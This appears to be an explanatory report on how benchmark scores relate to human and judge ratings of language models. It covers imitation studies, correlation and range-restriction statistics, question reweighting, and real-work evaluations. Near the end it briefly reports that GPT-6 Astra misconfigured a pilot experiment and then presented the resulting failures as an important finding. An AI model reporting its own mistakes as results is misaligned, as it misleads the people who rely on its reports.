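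Other work supports the claim that broad tests can miss differences in fine-grained classification ability. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) tested 15 models on four classification datasets, using five answer options with difficult distractors. CogVLM-Chat and LLaVA-NeXT 13B both averaged about 48% on eight general image question-answering tests, but on classification CogVLM-Chat scored 77.3% and LLaVA-NeXT 13B scored 58.1%.

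Training changes had similarly uneven effects. In one series of experiments, a better vision component raised the classification score by 5.0 points and the score on general tests by 1.2. Training the language model during the first stage, when it is normally kept fixed, added another 5.4 points to classification but only 0.4 to the general score. A developer who tracked only the general score would hardly have noticed either improvement. However, several of the general tests are multiple choice, so this result supports testing recognition separately more than it supports preferring fixed labels to free answers.

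Yu and colleagues also confirmed that a model's visual features can contain information that its answers don't reflect. On a set of remote-sensing images, Qwen3-VL answered 71.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while a simple classifier trained on its visual features scored 96.0%.

More training on classification can also help models recognise unfamiliar classes. *Fine-R1* (2026) tested models on naming types of aircraft, bird, car, dog, flower and pet without a list of options. Several small general models averaged 8–14%. A model trained for the task scored 78.3% on categories it had seen in training and 42.9% on new ones, where those general models scored at most about 8%.

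### Language models that pleased the raters

Two 2023 studies of language models found that people or LLM judges could give high ratings to models whose benchmark scores had hardly improved. At the time, many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed their models nearly matched ChatGPT.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of such data. Crowdworkers then compared pairs of answers to 255 prompts, one from a trained model and one from ChatGPT. Three of the 71 crowdworkers judged each pair. Overall, the crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

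However, broad training on ChatGPT conversations did not improve the models' scores on MMLU, a coding test or Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One model gave a neatly organised explanation of a machine-learning method in which almost everything was wrong.

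The raters were crowdworkers, not specialists, and the researchers had removed coding prompts because crowdworkers could not review them reliably. Experts might have caught more of the errors, but GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowdworkers' ratings.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained a separate copy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each of twelve instruction datasets. They tested each copy on benchmarks with known answers and on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compared the copy's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The contrast between the two kinds of test is clearest for four of the datasets.

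| Training data | MMLU (%) | School maths (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | not tested |
| CoT (worked solutions) | 44.2 | 40.0 | 6.0 |
| Flan V2 (research tasks) | 50.6 | 20.0 | 3.2 |
| Open Assistant (human-written chats) | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT (chatbot conversations) | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5 |

Training on worked solutions nearly tripled the maths score, but the resulting model won only 6% of comparisons. Training on Open Assistant barely changed the two benchmark scores, yet that model won 58%. Across the datasets, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in a model's answers. Some of that preference may be reasonable. Flan V2's training answers were on average less than a tenth as long as ShareGPT's, and a user who wants an explanation has good reason to reject an answer of only a few words.

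Human judgements were less misleading than the paper's abstract suggests. Eighteen researchers and students assessed answers to 332 instructions, and their judgements largely agreed with the benchmark results. In one case they disagreed with GPT-4, which gave a 7-billion-parameter model a higher win rate than a 65-billion-parameter model trained on different data (48.6% against 43.4%). The human raters marked more of the larger model's answers as acceptable.

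Later evidence supports the warning in both studies. For example, Feuer and colleagues found a mismatch between LLM-judge scores and results on tests with known answers. Checking whether specific answers were right exposed the weak models, and this doesn't require a fixed set of answers to choose from. MMLU is multiple choice, but the maths and Natural Questions tests ask for written answers and compare them with a key.

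### When a low label score misleads

A model can also score low on a classification test because the list of labels or the output format is unfamiliar. In tests by Kisel and colleagues, the prompt told models to choose from a list, but LLaVA-OneVision gave a name outside it for 26.8% of photos and GPT-4o for 5.3%. Replacing each of these answers with the listed name closest in meaning raised LLaVA-OneVision's score from 43.4% to 52.7%. Its score rose to 62.0% when it named the object without seeing a list and the researchers matched its answer to a label afterwards.

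The answer key can also be wrong. Annotators rechecked photos where GPT-4o's answer differed from a new label that had replaced ImageNet's original. In about half of these cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to the correct labels.

Format may also explain part of the losses in the language studies. Natural Questions requires an exact match, so a model that has learned to answer in full sentences can lose credit for correct answers. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the test, its score rose from 20% to 27%. So few examples are unlikely to have covered many of the test's facts, which means the original score probably understated what the model had already learned.

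Wang and colleagues found a similar loss on TyDiQA, a multilingual test, where training on ShareGPT lowered the score from 43.2 to 30.5. Missing facts can't be the reason, because the prompt includes a passage containing the answer. The model may have lost some of its multilingual ability, as the researchers suspect, or it may have given long answers that the word-overlap score penalised.

Format can also make training look more useful. Wang and colleagues found that the same ShareGPT training raised MMLU scores by 7 points, whereas Gudibande and colleagues saw no gain from similar data. Gudibande and colleagues put five solved examples in each MMLU prompt, while Wang and colleagues used none, so some of the 7 points may come from learning the answer format.

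An evaluator can detect many of these problems by counting invalid answers separately from wrong ones and rereading the items on which strong models disagree with the answer key. The failure that Zhang and colleagues found in LLaVA is harder to blame on the test's format. The model had the information but could not name the object even in its own words, so a user who asked it to identify a plant would have gotten the same wrong answer.

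### When the label is the job

For some uses, the label is all the model needs to provide, or the rest of the answer depends on it. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a blind person who asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat. If the model mistakes a deadly destroying angel for a button mushroom, an excellent explanation of how to cook it makes things worse. Similar problems arise when a car confuses a "stop" sign with a "do not enter" sign, or when a screening tool mixes up two diseases.

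Content moderation is simpler still, because the system only has to decide whether to flag a post. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts contain threats. One model flags nothing, and another catches 90 of the threats but also flags 198 harmless posts.

| | Flags nothing | Flags 288 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Recall for threats | 0% | 90% |
| Recall for harmless posts | 100% | 98% |
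| Share of flagged posts that are threats | none flagged | 31% |

The useless model has the higher accuracy, so even here the evaluator needs the error rates for each class. With them, a company can calculate that its staff would review 288 posts to find 90 threats, and that 10 threats would get through. It could not get those numbers from an essay by the model on what counts as a threat. Nor could it get them reliably from a random sample of 1,000 posts, which would contain only about ten threats, so each one missed would change recall by about 10 points. The evaluator should therefore include far more threats in the test than ordinary traffic contains, then use the recall for each class to calculate what would happen at the usual rate.

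## How the two kinds of score agree across models

Developers and buyers usually compare whole models, and they want to know whether the model with the better exam score will also write the replies people prefer. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so a cheap test that predicted them would be valuable. To measure how well a test predicts human ratings, researchers score a group of models both ways and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores.

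### What a correlation shows

Let $x_i$ be the benchmark score of model $i$ and $y_i$ its human rating, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

It is 1 if the models lie on a rising straight line when plotted, 0 if there is no linear trend, and −1 if they lie on a falling line. The rank correlation applies the same formula to the models' positions in the two rankings. With $n$ models and no ties, if $d_i$ is the number of places between model $i$'s two positions, it simplifies to

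$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Neither measure depends on how hard the tests are, so a high correlation across models is compatible with a large gap on matched questions.

A high correlation means that one score predicts the other, but the two tests may still measure different abilities. Among children, shoe size predicts vocabulary because both increase with age. Among language models, larger size and more training improve most abilities at once, so almost any two tests will correlate across a wide enough range of models.

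Researchers call this shared part a general factor. Write $g$ for a model's general quality, and suppose that two tests give the scores

$$z_1 = \lambda_1 g + e_1, \qquad z_2 = \lambda_2 g + e_2$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the contributions of skills specific to each test, unrelated to $g$ and to each other. If all the scores are on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the tests is $\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Two tests that each correlate at 0.9 with general quality will correlate at 0.81 with each other, even though they have no specific skill in common.

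Even when two scores correlate across models, training can improve one much more than the other. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) tested 26 chat models on seven Estonian tasks. Scores on multiple-choice school exams correlated strongly with scores on declension, which requires putting an adjective and a noun into the right grammatical case. Meta's chat version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 54.2% on the exams and 9.9% on declension. A version that the EstLLM project trained to improve its Estonian scored 57.5% on the exams and 81.1% on declension. A developer who tracked only the exam score would have missed nearly all of the improvement in declension.

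### Four models and 160 benchmarks

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared human ratings with benchmark scores for only four models, the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. They paid 2,104 annotators to compare the models' replies with those of GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale, with at least three people judging each pair. The data cover 11,291 comparisons of replies to single requests and 2,081 comparisons of longer conversations. Some requests had short factual answers, such as the name of the world's tallest mountain. Others were everyday writing tasks, such as making "I need you to stop parking in my space" sound friendlier.

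Schaeffer and colleagues averaged the human ratings into 55 scores per model, covering areas such as coding and writing, as well as their subdivisions. They also ran the models on standard benchmarks and separately counted the parts of a benchmark, such as the subjects in MMLU, which gave 160 scores per model. They correlated every benchmark score with every human score, producing 8,800 correlations, each based on four models.

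Most of the correlations were high. The benchmarks that best matched the human ratings included multiple-choice tests (HellaSwag, ARC, RACE and several MMLU subjects) and tests where the model writes a short answer (Natural Questions and TriviaQA). The study therefore compares human ratings with automatically graded tests in general, and answer format did not clearly separate the good predictors from the poor ones.

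One of the best predictors was a classification test of whether a model follows instructions that go against its habits. This fits the earlier evidence that tests with a fixed set of answers can measure instruction following.

Human ratings for language assistance and for open question answering did not correlate with most benchmarks. The result for open question answering surprised the researchers, because they thought OpenBookQA measured the same skill. But OpenBookQA is a multiple-choice science test, which makes the mismatch less surprising.

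Ratings for safety and for prompts meant to draw out dishonest or harmful replies correlated negatively with most benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety tests may be poor.

Four models are too few to support most of these detailed findings. If two scores are unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely with four models. About 10% of the correlations would be above 0.9 or below −0.9 by chance, or about 16 of the 160 benchmarks for each human score. The researchers considered it promising that every human score correlated, positively or negatively, with at least some benchmarks, but random numbers would probably have produced the same result.

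The exceptions are fragile for the same reason. Suppose a benchmark and a group of raters rank four models identically, so the rank correlation is 1. If the raters move the top model to last place and keep the others in order, the differences in position are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the correlation falls to 1 − (6 × 12)/(4 × 15) = −0.2. One model with unusual safety training could therefore turn a strong positive correlation into a negative one.

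There are too many positive correlations for luck to be a likely explanation, but model size could well explain them. Schaeffer and colleagues chose models from a single family to limit differences other than size. Larger models in the family tend to score higher on benchmarks and write better replies, and two scores that both rise with size will correlate whatever they measure. The 160 benchmarks therefore don't provide 160 independent pieces of evidence.

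The study also applies singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into separate patterns, to the table of correlations and reports that three patterns account for all of it. The researchers interpret the strongest as general ability and link the other two to safety, context and specialist knowledge.

However, the sample size guarantees that there will be no more than three. To calculate a correlation, one first subtracts each test's average from its scores. If $\tilde{x}_{ji}$ is the resulting score of model $i$ on test $j$, then

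$$\tilde{x}_{j1} + \tilde{x}_{j2} + \tilde{x}_{j3} + \tilde{x}_{j4} = 0$$

Any three of these numbers determine the fourth, so each test can vary in only three independent ways. A table of correlations built from these numbers therefore has at most three nonzero singular values, and random scores would almost certainly give exactly three. With ten models, the limit would have been nine. The relative sizes of the three singular values could still be informative, but four models that differ mainly in size would probably produce a dominant first value anyway.

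Finally, the researchers tried to predict human ratings from benchmark scores. They fitted a linear equation to three of the four models, used it to predict the fourth model's ratings, and repeated this for each model. Most predictions were close to the actual ratings. But with about 150 benchmark scores and only three models, countless equations fit the data perfectly, and the prediction depends on which one the method picks. The researchers also plotted the results for all areas together, which could make the predictions look better than they are. If ratings differ more between areas than between models, guessing each area's average would also come close. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result because the sample is small.

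### Studies with more models

Samples of a dozen or more models from different developers give better evidence. In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024) translated five English benchmarks into 20 other languages. Four were MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The fifth was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with written answers. For eight languages, they compared the average scores of 17 models with ratings calculated from Chatbot Arena votes in the same language.

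| Language | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Portuguese | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| German | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| French | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| English | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Italian | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Czech | 0.57 | 0.43 |

All the correlations are positive, and most are strong, so a model's average score on mostly closed tests was a useful guide to how people would vote. But with only 17 models, the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.89 for English and from 0.73 to 0.96 for Polish, so the differences between languages may be partly due to chance.

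The correlations also varied by benchmark. MMLU had the highest overall, including 0.81 in French. TruthfulQA reached only 0.36 in French and 0.34 in German, and neither was distinguishable from zero. HellaSwag correlated at 0.85 in Polish but 0.43 in English, perhaps because some models had seen the English questions in training.

Lillepalu and Alumäe collected their own votes on 12 of their models by having annotators compare anonymous replies to 57 open-ended questions, 47 translated from MT-Bench and 10 written for Estonia. The exam scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the resulting win scores. The correlation was 0.80 for writing the word that fits a definition, 0.48 for correcting grammar and 0.44 for summarising radio news.

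A multiple-choice exam therefore predicted people's opinions of open-ended answers much better than a summarising task did, although summarising looks more like what the annotators judged. The difference probably comes from the scoring. ROUGE-L, the word-overlap formula used to grade the summaries, penalises a good summary that uses different words from the reference. An instruction benchmark with a poor scoring rule can be less informative about open-ended ability than a closed test.

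Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts on answers to the open-ended questions correlated more closely with the annotators' verdicts (Pearson correlation of 0.94) than scores on any of the seven tasks did. This comparison favours the LLM judge, because it assessed answers to the same questions as the annotators, while the tasks used different questions.

Models can change places even when the scores agree this closely. In Lillepalu and Alumäe's win scores, four of the 12 models moved by two places and six by one, although they write that no model moved by more than one. The squared differences add up to 4 × 4 + 6 × 1 = 22, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − (6 × 22)/(12 × 143), or 0.92. GPT-4o, one of the four, was sixth by the annotators' judgments and fourth by Claude's.

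The content of a closed test also affects how well it predicts preferences. Lillepalu and Alumäe cite research in which Chinese benchmarks written for Chinese speakers correlated at 0.68 with human judgements, while translated ones correlated at 0.47 to 0.49. In Korean, a local version of MMLU reached 0.94 and a translated version 0.86. A low correlation may therefore be due to unsuitable questions, whatever the answer format.

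### Why agreement weakens among similar models

Buyers usually choose among a few strong models. A correlation measured over a wide range of models, including some that are years out of date, can be badly misleading for that choice.

A benchmark's correlation with human ratings can be much lower among models with similar benchmark scores than across a broad mix of models. Suppose the correlation across the broad mix is 0.90. With both scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the benchmark accounts for 0.90² = 0.81 of the variance in ratings, and other influences account for 0.19. Among models whose benchmark scores have only 30% of the original standard deviation, the benchmark's contribution shrinks to 0.81 × 0.30² = 0.073, while the other influences still contribute 0.19. The benchmark then accounts for 0.073 out of 0.263, or 28% of the variance, and the correlation falls to √0.28, or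 about 0.53.

In general, if $r$ is the correlation over the full range and $u$ is the restricted standard deviation divided by the full one, the restricted correlation is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

This formula for range restriction assumes that the two scores are linearly related and that the scatter around the line is the same for weak and strong models. The differences between models are smaller, but the benchmark and the size of the scatter are unchanged.

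The effect on a buyer's decision is easier to see with pairs of models. If both scores are normally distributed, the probability that the model with the higher benchmark score also has the higher rating is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

At a correlation of 0.90, the model with the higher benchmark score is the preferred one in 86% of pairs. This falls to 68% at a correlation of 0.53, where chance would give 50%.

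The Estonian results follow this pattern. The published scores give a correlation of 0.84 between exam scores and win scores across all 12 models, slightly below the 0.86 the paper reports. Three small models scored far below the rest on the exams, at 54% to 57%. Without them, the spread of exam scores halves and the correlation falls to 0.54. The formula predicts 0.61, which is close for a sample of nine models.

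At the top of the exam ranking, the scores barely distinguish the models at all.

| Model | Exam accuracy (%) | Human win score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.5 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.0 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 90.0 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.0 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 76.0 | 0.64 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o were within half a point of one another on the exams but had very different win scores. Gemma 2 27B had a higher win score than GPT-4o despite scoring 14 points lower on the exams. Some of this could be chance, since there were only 57 questions, but the exams would have been a poor way to choose among these models.

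A wider spread of ability among the models may also explain why benchmarks and votes agreed more closely in Polish than in English. Some of the models that Thellmann and colleagues tested, such as Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, were good at English benchmarks but much weaker in other languages. Models with similar ability in English can therefore differ widely in Polish, which makes them easier to rank.

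Measurement error weakens agreement further. Write $R_x$ and $R_y$ for the reliability of each score, meaning the share of its variance that comes from real differences between models. The observed correlation is then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and a set of human ratings has 0.7, they will correlate at only 0.79 even if they measure the same ability. Reliability also falls when models are similar, because the real differences between them are smaller relative to the measurement error.

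A low correlation among leading models is therefore weak evidence that open-ended tests measure a separate ability. This applies to the weak correlations that Feuer and colleagues found between an LLM judge's scores and tests with known answers, since all eight models they compared were leading ones. But a narrow range and noise don't explain all the differences between formats, because some models changed rank when researchers removed the answer options from the same questions.

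### Reweighting the questions

Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, studied a far larger sample and found much weaker agreement. They used question-by-question results for 4,364 models on five benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the maths problems in MATH. There were too many models for people to rate, so they used reward models, which are trained to predict which replies a rater would prefer. These scored each model's replies to prompts from IFEval, which was not one of the five benchmarks, for helpfulness or honesty.

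Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the ordinary benchmark average had a rank correlation of only 0.04 to 0.20 with these preference scores. The model with the higher average was also the preferred one in 48% to 57% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers then tested whether the benchmarks contained useful information that the average had obscured. An average gives every question the same weight. They instead learned a weight $w_q$ for each question $q$, so that model $i$ scores

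$$s_i = \sum_q w_q x_{iq}$$

where $x_{iq}$ is its result on that question. For every pair in which the reward model preferred model $i$ to model $j$, the training procedure adds a penalty of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred model leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. The procedure adjusts the weights to minimize the total penalty, so questions that help put the models in the preferred order get more weight.

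Gutierrez and colleagues learned the weights from models below a certain size and tested them on larger ones. The table gives the rank correlation with each reward model's preferences before and after reweighting.

| Size of the models tested | Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | Helpfulness (GPT2) | Honesty (ArmoRM) | Honesty (DPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion or more | 0.25 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.55 | 0.25 → 0.69 | 0.23 → 0.69 |
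| 30 billion or more | 0.33 → 0.71 | 0.05 → 0.39 | 0.37 → 0.73 | 0.32 → 0.71 |
| 70 billion or more | 0.15 → 0.71 | 0.04 → 0.33 | 0.20 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.66 |

The answers to existing questions, most of them multiple choice, therefore contained much more information about preferences than the average score did. A benchmark average can be almost uncorrelated with preferences because it mixes relevant and irrelevant questions. Choosing a single relevant task helped a great deal. Of the 52 tasks in the five benchmarks, the one that best matched the preferences had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.54 with them among the largest models.

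Range restriction alone does not explain the low starting figures. If it did, the correlation would fall steadily as smaller models drop out, but three of the four columns have their highest starting value at 30 billion parameters. The contrast with the 0.72 that Thellmann and colleagues found in English is hard to interpret. The two studies used different models and benchmarks, and one used human votes while the other used reward models, which may have their own stylistic biases.

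Reweighting is not yet a practical substitute for human ratings. It needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. Some groups of as few as 20 models could be enough, but the researchers found these by trying many groups and could not identify a good one in advance. The method also needs a trusted ranking to learn from, and anyone who has one may not need the benchmark. Even a perfect prediction would not show that the questions measure helpfulness, because the weights could favour questions that correlate with helpfulness without measuring it.

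### Tied on an index, apart on real work

If one general factor explains most differences between models, a single number should be a good summary of what they can do. The research group Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. This two-point gap means little, since *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts Fable 5.1 at 166.

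Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. Astra and Fable 5.1 are almost level overall, but Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the maths version of the index and scored 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. On these scores, a company would choose Astra for maths and Fable 5.1 for software engineering.

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the researchers score each result against a rubric of what they would expect from an employee. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were close on the index, were also level on these tasks, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

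*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November results for six models, including the next versions of these two models. The researchers graded the models' work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six met the standard for employees.

This difference is better evidence of a limit on automatically graded benchmarks in general than of one on fixed-label tests in particular, because the index also includes software engineering benchmarks in which models have to write code. Designers tend to choose tasks that a program can mark, which usually means tasks with a clear definition of success. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or learning a style from examples.

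Some of the failures would be hard to test for automatically. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A program could have checked that the experiment ran and that the report contained results, but recognising the mistake required someone to ask whether the conclusion made sense. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic, it had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer's was simple and clear.

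The 17-point gap is only one comparison, and the October test had just 11 tasks. Completely passing two of them instead of completely failing them would raise a model's average by 18 points, so a few tasks that suit one model could produce most of the gap. The percentages are also hard to interpret as amounts of work, because some criteria are much easier to meet than others.

The same two models ranked in the opposite order on another set of professional tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though it describes the model as bad at software engineering. Realistic open-ended tasks therefore don't produce a single correct ranking either, so a buyer still has to check which tasks resemble the work the model will do.
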